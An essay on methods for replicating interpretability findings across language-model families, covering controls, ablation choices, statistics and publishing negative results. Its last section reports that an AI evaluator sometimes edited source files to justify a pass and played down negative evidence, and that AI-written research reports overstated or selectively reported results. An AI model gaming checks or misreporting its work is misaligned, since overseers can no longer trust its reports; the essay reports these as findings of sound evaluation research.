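*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies how five Pythia models copy from earlier in a prompt. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should predict "D". The model tested on a reversed version, in which the answer comes before the sequence, got 0% right. There was no behaviour to explain, so the researchers didn't look for a circuit. Partial ability is harder to deal with. Pythia-70M copied common words correctly 67% of the time but rarer ones only 30%, while the larger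 models always scored at least 93%. The researchers kept the small model in the study and qualified its results.

A chat template, the fixed set of markers that instruction-tuned models are usually trained with around each message, can change a task without causing a visible error. In the indirect-object task, a model has to continue an unfinished sentence, but inside a template the sentence becomes a message to answer. The model might start its reply with "It" instead of "Mary", which would not be evidence against name-mover heads. Measuring the behaviour with and without the template before examining the model's internals would reveal the problem.

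### Tuning and code

Tuning two models equally means running the same search on both, even if it leads to different settings. Da Silva and colleagues' function vectors, for example, worked far more often after a search than with the default settings. Circuit size is another setting that matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which removes connections one by one if losing them barely changes the output. In Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC ones were right only 2% of the time, while EAP-IG circuits with five times as many connections were right 60% of the time. A replicator who tested only the smaller size might have concluded that the model had no copying circuit. After any such search, the final score should come from prompts that weren't used in it.

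Code written for one architecture can fail on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the original ACDC code with a different implementation because its measurements failed on Pythia models. Pythia also runs attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, so a script that reads the residual stream between them has no equivalent place to read it, and might return something else without an error.

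Shared software reduces this risk. *nnterp* (2025) describes a library that gives 21 architecture families a common interface and includes tests for new models. Its developers warn that subtle bugs can still get past those tests. Two quick checks help with any library. Replacing an activation with itself should leave the model's predictions unchanged, and replacing a layer's entire output with different values should change them.

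### Can the method find something that is there?

A positive control applies the method to an effect that researchers already know exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed one because their main result was negative. They extracted separate circuits for rare and common words, and found that the circuits contained different connections but worked almost equally well on each other's words. They concluded that there was no reliable evidence of separate computations, but perhaps their method couldn't have detected any.

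They therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on feed-forward components. The full method detected the difference in all six. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas connections specific to one range of word frequencies provided 81% to 97% of the benefit on other ranges. The control makes the negative result much more credible, but attention and feed-forward components are easy to tell apart, so the method could still have missed a subtler difference.

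A method can also pass a positive control only in part. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on completing a date range with a later year. Earlier research had explained how GPT-2 small does this. The transcoders found features that promote larger numbers, but some of the most influential ones took little account of the starting year, and could promote 62 even when that year ended in 90. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of five. The researchers had chosen all the features using one prompt, which may explain some of these irregularities. If the same method gave similarly messy results in a new model family, it would be premature to conclude that the family had a messier mechanism.

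A method that works in one model may not work in another. The random-token test for induction heads is a convenient control. If activation patching can't find heads that this test has already identified, its failure to find a more complicated circuit is weak evidence that the circuit is absent. *InterpBench* (2024) offers another option, a set of semi-synthetic transformers for evaluating interpretability methods.

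Other heads can compensate for an ablated head and hide its effect even when the method works, as happened with GPT-2 small's name-mover heads. If a second model has the same heads but backups that compensate more fully, single-head ablation will show a large effect in the first model and almost none in the second. Researchers can check for this by ablating the suspected backups as well, or by measuring each head's direct contribution to the output, which excludes its effects through later layers. They can also insert the head's normal activation into a run on altered prompts and see whether it restores the answer.

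### Line-break counting in open models

A 2025 Anthropic paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, reported that a closed language model keeps track of how many characters it has written since the last line break. This helps it continue text with lines of similar width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same behaviour and representation in open models.

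The researchers took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them into lines of up to 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a break where a line ended. Some tokenizers have a separate token for a line break, while others also merge it with spaces or other characters, so the researchers counted any token containing a line break as a predicted break. Accepting only the separate token would have marked some models' correct predictions as wrong.

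GPT-2 models got 12% to 20% right. Pythia improved from 36% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 410 million, and the Gemma 2 models reached 71% to 78%. GPT-2 XL is several times larger than Pythia-410M but scored 44 points lower, so size can't explain the gap. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible but untested, since the families also differ in tokenizer and position encoding.

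They then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last break. They also averaged the activations at each character count and used PCA to measure how much of the variation lay in three directions.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variation in top three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
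| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 0.79 | 5 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (family) | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

The count was therefore readable in most of the models, usually from a compact part of the activations. In Llama and Gemma 2, many SAE features fired only over a narrow range of positions, such as around the 62nd character, and the top 20 together covered almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often left out their connection with position.

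One part of the original result didn't replicate. The closed model's signal peaked in very early layers, but the best layer was never among the first two in any open model. It is hard to know how much this matters, because layer 5 of Llama's 32 is still early and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the closed model.

The replication also doesn't show whether the models use the count. Probe scores didn't track behaviour closely. Pythia-160M had a slightly better probe than Pythia-410M but predicted far fewer line breaks, and Gemma 3 4B had a weak probe but, like every Gemma 3 model tested, got at least 64% right. A linear probe could miss a count stored along a curve, or detect one that the model doesn't use. Changing the count inside a model and checking whether the line break moves would be a better test.

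GPT-2 fails the behavioural check because it rarely predicts the line breaks, so a character count would be less useful to it. Its weak signal is therefore consistent with the claim that models wrap text by counting characters.

T-Tech's web version of the study also plots the averaged activations along the top two PCA directions. They curve around the origin as the count rises, anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma 2. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, and flipping one reverses the rotation, so this is not evidence that the models differ, although the web version treats it as a real difference. One full turn takes about 155 characters in all three models, close to the length of a line. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because PCA tends to produce such curves from anything that changes smoothly. Running the same analysis on untrained models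 would show how much of the shape depends on learning.

### What random weights can reveal

An untrained model is a null model, a version of the system without the supposed cause. If a pattern also appears in an untrained model, it isn't evidence of learned computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

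They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several randomised versions. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, with or without keeping the original token vectors. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated that feature. A feature received a high interpretability score if these judgements were accurate.

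The SAEs on random models often scored about as well as those on trained models, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance only in a separate control, where the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that SAEs can score well on random models because each token normally starts from the same vector every time. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on "cat" and is easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing.

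Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens in trained models than in random ones, where they mostly fired on one or a few. They claim only that the average score can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. High scores in both Llama and Qwen would therefore not establish that the two families had learned similar features.

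The right null model depends on the claim. Random weights suit claims about learning, and shuffled labels suit claims that a probe reads a particular concept. If researchers searched for the strongest components, the null has to include that search. Gröger and colleagues' correction for CKA includes the search for the best pair of layers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does the same for attention heads by shuffling the labels within pairs of prompts and repeating the whole selection procedure each time.

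### Circuit scores depend on the ablation method

A replication can also fail because the two studies ablated components differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what they replaced the original activation with, and whether they replaced it at every token.

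Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had originally received a faithfulness score of 87%. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating single connections raised the score, and ablating at every token lowered it.

The result also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The percentage can be enormous on prompts where the full model has almost no preference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such values to the measure, not to a serious fault in the circuit.

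Some of the variation reflects a real difference in what each ablation tests. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One connection carried only the position of each token. Setting it to zero destroyed that information, but replacing it with the activation from another prompt did not, because positions are the same in every prompt. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Similarly, zero ablation tests whether the indirect-object circuit includes the decision to output a name, whereas mean ablation treats that decision as given.

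Some findings are less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Under all three ablation methods tried, removing the relevant heads made the model return to ordinary addition, and its accuracy on the modified sums fell to 0%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero isn't a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. This precaution is also sensible when comparing model families, because zero may be much further from normal activity in one model than in another.

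Disagreement between methods needs careful interpretation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one range of word frequencies helped 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on that range than on others. This difference was statistically significant in all five models when they replaced activations with those from altered prompts. It nearly vanished under zero ablation, so they attributed it to the replacement method. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models' accuracy almost to chance, leaving little room for a difference to appear. Under mean ablation, the difference in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though it wasn't significant. These follow-up tests therefore don't establish whether the small advantage is real.

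### How small is small enough?

A result that isn't statistically significant can be compatible with a large effect. Suppose a probe reached 60% accuracy in the original model on questions where guessing gives 50%. In a replication, a probe in a new model gets 25 of 50 questions right. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. The observed accuracy matches guessing, but the interval includes 60%, so the test can't rule out the original 10-point effect.

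To claim a negative result, a researcher has to choose the smallest effect of interest, below which the finding would no longer matter. Half the original effect might be reasonable for a scientific claim. For a safety monitor, the limit could be the smallest improvement that would justify using it. The researcher has to choose this limit before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever limit gives the answer they prefer.

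An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects beyond that limit in either direction. It usually consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely inside the limits. With a limit of 10 points in the example, the interval would have to fit between 40% and 60%. Fifty questions give an interval of 38% to 62%, which is slightly too wide. With 68 questions, the test would succeed if accuracy came out at exactly 50%. The researcher would need about 215 questions for an 80% chance of success when the probe is truly guessing, and about four times as many for a limit of 5 points.

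If an interval excludes zero but lies within the limits, there is an effect, but it is too small to matter. Researchers should also state what size of effect they could have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their main comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### What each outcome allows

It helps to rerun the analysis in the original model before attributing a failure to the new one. If the result doesn't recur there with the same prompts and measure, the original report is in doubt. The result may also recur but shrink once someone corrects a mistake, as DoLa's reported gain did. If it recurs, holds up after any corrections and passes other checks, a difference between the models becomes the more likely explanation.

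In the table, "checks passed" means that the new model performs the same task and that a suitably tuned method passes a positive control.

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The new model can't perform the behaviour | The models differ in behaviour; the claim about the mechanism remains untested |
| The positive control fails | Inconclusive, because the method may not work in this model |
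| Checks passed, but the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter | Inconclusive; more data could settle it |
| Checks passed, the interval lies within the limits, and backups don't explain the result | Negative: any effect in this model is too small to matter |
| The effect appears under one ablation method, and a direct comparison shows that it differs under another | The claim holds only for the question that method tests |
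| The effect appears equally in random weights | No evidence of learned computation; apply the same control to the original model |
| The same function appears in different layers or heads | The functional claim replicates; the claim about location doesn't |
| The original result recurs in its own model but not in retrained copies | The finding describes one model instance |
| The original result holds up in its own model, and the new model gives a negative result | The models differ, but the cause is unknown |
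| The original result disappears in its own model after a correction or a proper control | The original finding was wrong, and the new model isn't an exception to it |
| The original model is unavailable, and the new model gives a negative result | The claim fails in the new model; the original may be wrong or specific to its model |

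## Why and how should discarded hypotheses and negative results be published?

Suppose a team tests 20 independent, false hypotheses about a model. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. If the team publishes only that success, readers see a single test with a 5% risk of a false positive.

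Only the team knows how many tests it ran, so readers can't allow for the other 19 unless the team reports them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each hypothesis then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the risk of any false success back to about 5%.

### How choices multiply the tests

Interpretability researchers can run this many tests without thinking of them as separate hypotheses. In the table, a team looks for an effect that doesn't exist and tries every combination of its options. Each row adds a choice to those in the rows above it.

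| Choice | Tests so far | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, prompt format, measure and model | 1 | 5% |
| Four layers | 4 | 19% |
| Three prompt formats | 12 | 46% |
| Two measures | 24 | 71% |
| Five models | 120 | 99.8% |

These figures assume independent tests. Neighbouring layers and similar prompts often give similar results, which lowers the risk of a false success. Searching over attention heads raises that risk, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven false successes on average.

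Testing more models doesn't automatically help. If the team picks the best of the 24 combinations separately in each of five models, a nonexistent effect has an 18% chance of appearing in all five and a 54% chance of appearing in at least four. Either result would look like a successful replication across families. If the team fixed one combination in advance and used it for every model, the chance of the effect appearing in all five would be about one in three million. Testing each model's chosen settings on new prompts would bring the false-positive risk in each model back to 5%.

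### What other researchers lose

Selective publication also distorts reviews of the evidence. Social Science Space's *unknown unknowns the war on null and negative results* (2014) cites a finding by Hopewell and colleagues that papers with statistically significant results were about four times as likely to be published as those without. Nobody has measured this ratio for interpretability, but suppose a mechanism exists in 10 of 20 model families, and 20 teams each correctly test a different one. If 80% of the positive results and 20% of the negative results are published, a reviewer will find eight positive results and two negative ones, and conclude that the mechanism exists in 80% of families instead of 50%.

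Researchers also waste time on ideas that others have already tried. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this is a growing problem in machine learning because so many people work on similar questions. A third team may try an idea that has already failed for two others if neither published the result, whereas everyone can see the overlap when two teams publish similar successes.

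The cost of this is hard to estimate. Hudson Reuss (2025), in *The state of null results*, gives an estimate of €26 billion a year for research in Europe that is never published. That figure covers far more than negative results, and she works for Springer Nature, a publisher with an interest in more research being published.

### Sparse autoencoders as probes

The best-known negative result in interpretability concerns SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published findings that they didn't think suited a paper. They and many others had put a lot of work into SAEs, but nobody had a list of a model's true features to check SAEs against. The team therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

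They hypothesised that a probe using only a few SAE features would generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something like a word count. They ran the main test on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen.

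The ordinary probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe fitted the training data but did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

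Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the hypothesis had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs may also have missed some of the relevant concepts, learned them imprecisely, or represented accidental patterns as well as they represented the relevant concepts. The SAEs did help the team notice, through a feature that responded to question marks, that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

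Afterwards the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including model organisms of deception. It kept SAEs as one tool among several. The researchers said their own results wouldn't have justified this change without similar findings from other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

Some readers thought the test was unfair. One pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when researchers already have clean labelled examples. The model's concept might also differ slightly from the labelled one, in which case an SAE could find the model's concept and still score badly. They suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, accepted that people who had expected SAEs to give an exhaustive and accurate account of a model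 should change their minds. He had always treated SAEs as a kind of clustering, and thought most of the value of interpretability was in cases where no labelled data isolates the concept of interest.

Given these replies, the result is strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B when labels are available, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. Readers could work out this difference because the team described its data, probes and doubts in detail.

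In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes more broadly, on 113 classification datasets. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. The difference between the two scores measures what a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available. They found no advantage, even with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar test data.

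The team's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes several early successes that later disappeared. SAE probes seemed to win on some datasets with many wrong labels, but only because the researchers had compared the highest test scores. When they chose methods on validation data, as someone using the probes would have to, they could no longer reliably pick the better method. In another experiment, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2% of datasets when they also used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used every token in the prompt. That 19.6% fell to 8.7% against a baseline that also used every token, so a team that had stopped after the first comparison could have published the higher figure as a success.

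A reader pointed out a weakness in the study. It used the same layer for every dataset, but a concept may be concentrated in a few features at one layer and not at another. One of the researchers agreed that this favoured the ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites the growing number of negative results as a reason for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic data whose true features were known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

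### Projects written up late or in part

In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Josh Engels describes a project that he, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann left unpublished for almost a year. An ordinary SAE feature is a single direction, but language models represent some concepts in a plane. GPT-2, for example, arranges the days of the week roughly in a circle. The researchers tried to find such planes directly by sorting an SAE's features into fixed groups and applying a smaller penalty when features in the same group fire together. If two features fire with strengths 3 and 4, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 when they belong to different groups and √(3² + 4²) = 5 when they share one.

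They first tried this on synthetic data containing 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. The SAE learned the same direction twice within each group. An extra penalty fixed that, but the SAE still used several groups for each circle, a problem the team never really solved. In GPT-2, features in the same group were often related, but an ordinary SAE followed by clustering might have found the same examples. Both kinds of SAE needed many features to represent the circles for weekdays and months.

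Engels wrote the project up after several people told him they wanted to work on the same problem. One reader replied that they had also tried grouping features, for a different purpose, and had struggled to make it work, so at least two attempts had gone unreported. Engels also lists ideas the team never tried, which gives the next researcher a place to start. The simplest was to regroup features during training by how often they fired together. He uses "negative" carefully, to mean that three months of work had produced nothing useful, not that the method had failed a particular test.

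A larger project shows how incomplete a report can be even when researchers are open about failure. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They found that several early feed-forward layers look up the answer, but reported that they couldn't explain how the neurons do it. They recommended that others treat those layers as a lookup table and study the representations they produce.

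Looking back, one team member still considered the project's results fairly negative. The project had taken much longer than it should have, and few others had built on it. But it had helped turn this researcher away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and had produced techniques that seemed widely useful.

The published account mentioned a toy model that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, but readers couldn't find the experiment. The team explained privately that it had run several toy experiments and left them out because the results were all negative. In 2025, an independent researcher built another toy model of memorisation, although Nanda had warned that the problem was "cursed". This model memorised random true-or-false facts, so it didn't repeat the earlier experiments exactly, but a page about them might still have saved some of the work.

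In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, the independent researcher briefly describes three projects. The toy model stored about two bits of information per parameter, which the researcher later learned was a standard result. How it stored the facts depended on coincidences among them, so there was probably no further meaning to find. In another project, the researcher looked for how language models multiply and found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, but ablating it had no significant effect. The last project improved a relative of SAEs that needs less compute by 10% on one measure. The researcher dropped it because the features didn't seem good enough to justify more time.

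Each entry links to a brief write-up and code, although a reader found that one repository was private. The same reader said these were hardly failures and asked for projects that had been abandoned earlier, including embarrassing mistakes. Such early failures are probably the most common and the least likely to be published.

### The case against publishing failures

In *No to negative data*, a column for *The Scientist*, the biologist Steven Wiley (2008) argued that most negative results aren't worth publishing. He wrote that only a few hypotheses are correct but "essentially an infinite number of ideas are not correct". He could remember a positive result by connecting it with a concept, but didn't know what to do with a negative one. He already struggled to follow the literature and thought a flood of negative results would make this nearly impossible. He made an exception for drugs that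 don't work, because society needs to know about them.

Olsen, Anderson and Sprott took the opposite view in the same magazine, arguing in *Publish Negative Results* that such data are an integral part of scientific progress. This is true of some negative results, but Wiley is right that nobody needs a paper on every bad idea. His argument is weakest when somebody has already published the positive claim. If researchers believe that one or two heads handle number comparison, and a good test finds no such heads in another model family, the negative result corrects that specific belief. The number of possible results is also limited, since ten published claims and 14 model families make 140 combinations, which fit in one table.

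According to *No to Negative Data* (2008), a summary from EASE, an association of science editors, Wiley's alternative was for scientists to treat published results more sceptically. But readers who are equally sceptical of every paper still can't distinguish a team that tested one hypothesis from a team that tested 20, so they need to know how many tests each team ran.

Another objection is that a negative result may come from a weak test. A bug or a badly chosen layer can easily hide a real effect. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same problem, since careful tuning or a convenient choice of dataset can produce a small improvement. That is fair, but they acknowledge that coding errors are more often associated with negative results, and say that usable code matters even more for those. Their definition doesn't help here, because it counts a result as negative whenever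 the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, even if the test was too weak to detect anything.

They also want reviewers to favour surprising negative results over obvious ones. This makes sense for full papers, because it keeps the amount of reading manageable. In a table of results across models, however, leaving out the expected failures would bring back the bias that the table is meant to remove.

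Researchers also get little credit for negative results. At the end of 2024, Springer Nature surveyed more than 11,000 researchers in all fields. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* reports that 85% thought it important to share null results, but only 68% of those who had obtained null results had shared them in any form. Nearly two-thirds thought sharing would help prevent duplicated research. The publisher warns in *The benefits of sharing null results* that people who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower.

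The SAE cases suggest that researchers can get credit for negative results, at least if they are experienced and many people care about the result. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and the moderators of the forum LessWrong featured Smith and colleagues' post partly because it reported negative results. A student with an unsuccessful three-month project has less reason to expect credit, so writing it up has to take little effort. It will if most of the record already exists.

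### Keeping a log

A hypothesis log is a dated file with one entry for each explanation the researchers decide to test. They write the hypothesis, prediction and test before seeing the result, and complete the entry afterwards. The entry below, including its model and numbers, is invented. It is about a team trying to replicate a finding about number comparison.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
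| Hypothesis | One attention head carries most of the "greater than" signal in Model B |
| Prediction, 3 March | Patching at least one head will restore 0.20 or more of the difference between "Yes" and "No" answers |
| Test | Patch each head separately on 250 pairs of questions; measure the best head again on 250 new pairs |
| Models | Model B only: 7 billion parameters, 32 layers of 32 heads |
| Number of tests | 1,024 heads, one prompt format, one measure |
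| Checks | The model answers 97% of questions correctly; the same patching code finds its known induction heads |
| Result, 5 March | The best head restores 0.06 on the new pairs (95% interval 0.04 to 0.08) |
| Label | Contradicted for single heads; untested for groups of heads |
| Reason for dropping | The whole interval lies far below 0.20 |
| What would revive it | Two heads that together restore 0.20 or more, or a larger effect with "less than" questions |
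| Code | Script, prompts and random seed in the project's public folder |

The reason for dropping an idea matters because researchers often drop ideas without finding evidence against them. They run out of computing time, lose interest or find something more promising. The next researcher would draw very different conclusions from "we stopped because the features looked poor" and "we stopped because the effect was smaller than our limit". The last part of the log is useful for the same reason. If someone later develops a better way to patch groups of heads, they can search old logs for hypotheses worth testing again.

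Researchers can reasonably log only the ideas that led to a run on a model, since readers have to count those tests. They can log exploratory work as a single entry giving the approximate number of things they tried, as long as they then test whatever they found on new data.

### A table with every cell filled

Researchers studying several models can combine their entries into a table with a row for each claim and a column for each model. They choose the claims and models before the first test and fill in every cell. This example is also invented.

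| Claim | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some heads pass the random-token induction test | Supported | Supported | Supported | Untested: no attention heads |
| One head carries most of the "greater than" signal | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive: patching missed the known induction heads | Untested: no attention heads |
| A linear probe can read the answer halfway through the model | Supported | Supported | Inconclusive: interval too wide | Supported |

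Researchers should write "contradicted" only for a true negative result, which an equivalence test can establish, and "inconclusive" when a test didn't settle the question. They should write "untested" when they ran no suitable test, and give the reason in the cell. If all three appeared as a dash, a reader might assume that the claim about a single head had failed in three models, when the evidence contradicts it in only one.

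Publishing the full table also discourages selective reporting. Without it, a team could truthfully write that the claim in the second row held in Model A and leave out the other results. When readers can see every cell, the team can say at most that the claim held in one model, failed in another and remains open in the other two. The wording of a general claim should likewise match the models tested.

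The researchers also have to decide in advance how they will assign labels. Sadeghi and Becker did this when they compared steering vectors with probes. If they had left the cut-offs open, it would have been tempting to move one slightly and turn several inconclusive comparisons into findings. The written rules should cover the measure, the smallest effect of interest, the settings the team will search, the reasons for excluding a model and the point at which testing stops. Researchers can still change a rule if it proves unworkable, provided they say so and report the result under both versions.

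### Releasing the code

Shared code lets other people find out why two results differ. In one exchange on LessWrong, Engels tried to reproduce another researcher's finding about clustering activations in Pythia. His clusters explained 60% of the variance, less than the other researcher had reported. After reading the original code, he suspected that it calculated the total variance without first subtracting the average activation, which inflates the score. With that formula, his own score rose to 72%, much closer to the reported figure but still below it.

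Publishing the parts of a reproduction that didn't match the original also helps. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) releases software for running interpretability experiments as a fixed sequence of steps, and tests it on two earlier studies. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the patching experiment ranked the three name-mover heads as the strongest contributors, as expected. But changing the queries these heads receive from the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference for only two of them, and raised it slightly for the third. Ablating all three name movers changed the logit difference only from 3.48 to 3.52.

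The second study concerned a direction for truth in Llama 2 13B. Adding it to false statements had an effect of 0.88, compared with 0.85 in the original, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.97. Some probe accuracies matched less well, differing by up to about 10.5 percentage points. The paper reports these mismatches along with the successes, so anyone who runs the released notebooks knows what to expect.

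### Review before the results are known

In a registered report, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan for peer review before collecting the data, while reviewers can still improve the design. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan and explain any changes. They therefore can't switch to a more successful hypothesis without disclosing it.

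Karl and colleagues suggest a lighter version of registered reports for machine learning. Authors would first submit a paper without the results, and reviewers would make an initial decision on the idea and the experimental design. The authors would then add the results for a final decision. This reduces reviewers' bias towards positive results. It offers less protection than a registered report because the authors may already have run the experiments and chosen which ones to describe, and because the final decision can take the results into account.

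Preregistration, in which researchers publish a plan without necessarily having it reviewed, hasn't caught on in machine learning despite a NeurIPS workshop on it. Karl and colleagues think one reason is that the field moves quickly and researchers need to be flexible. This is a good reason not to require preregistration for exploratory work, such as a first search for a circuit. It is better suited to replication in other model families, because the claim already exists, the models are public, and researchers can decide on the test before they load any of them.

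Workshops are an easier place to publish a negative result from exploratory work. Karl and colleagues point to *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a workshop at NeurIPS, and the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*. An online journal for negative results in the same areas had seen little activity in the years before they wrote. They also recommend the simpler option of describing failed attempts in an appendix to an otherwise successful paper. That may be the best place for most discarded hypotheses, because people who want to extend the successful result are the most likely to try the same alternatives.

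### Judging research by rerunning it

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code, so they mostly judge the written account. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether an AI agent could evaluate interpretability research by running the code as well. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold on new data or another model. It marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a fail.

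MechEvalAgent evaluated 30 pieces of research. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published study. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as which circuit detects sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent went through its checklists three times for each piece, and an item passed only if it passed every time. Three of the paper's authors also went through the same checklists, with one author assigned to each piece.

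More than 90% of the pieces failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. One failed item in any of the three runs was enough to count, and some failures were as minor as a missing software package, so these figures sound worse than they are. Other failures were serious. One AI-written report said that its results strongly supported a circuit for the indirect-object task, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 between the scores of the circuit and the full model without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the omission made the result look worse, but readers would have had no warning if it had made the result look better.

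MechEvalAgent agreed with the human evaluators on more than 80% of checks. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The consistency checks, for example, failed about 27% of the time, and two evaluators who failed items at random at that rate would agree on 60% of them. Running the code made a large difference. Agreement with the human evaluators averaged about 45% for two other versions, one that could read the code but not run it and one that was given only the final report.

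MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the human evaluators found, and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, it found 86% of the 138 problems and the human evaluators found 63%. The evaluators rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they also wrote the paper, and only one person checked each piece of research. They took an average of 2.2 hours per piece, while MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-written research and about an hour for repositories written by people.

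The 20 problems that only people found included a case of selective reporting. An AI agent had reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across a set of tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone. In early runs, MechEvalAgent itself sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, or played down negative evidence, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tightened its instructions. When it tested a finding on another model, it sometimes checked only whether early layers had the same general function, which the human evaluators didn't accept as evidence that the finding generalised.

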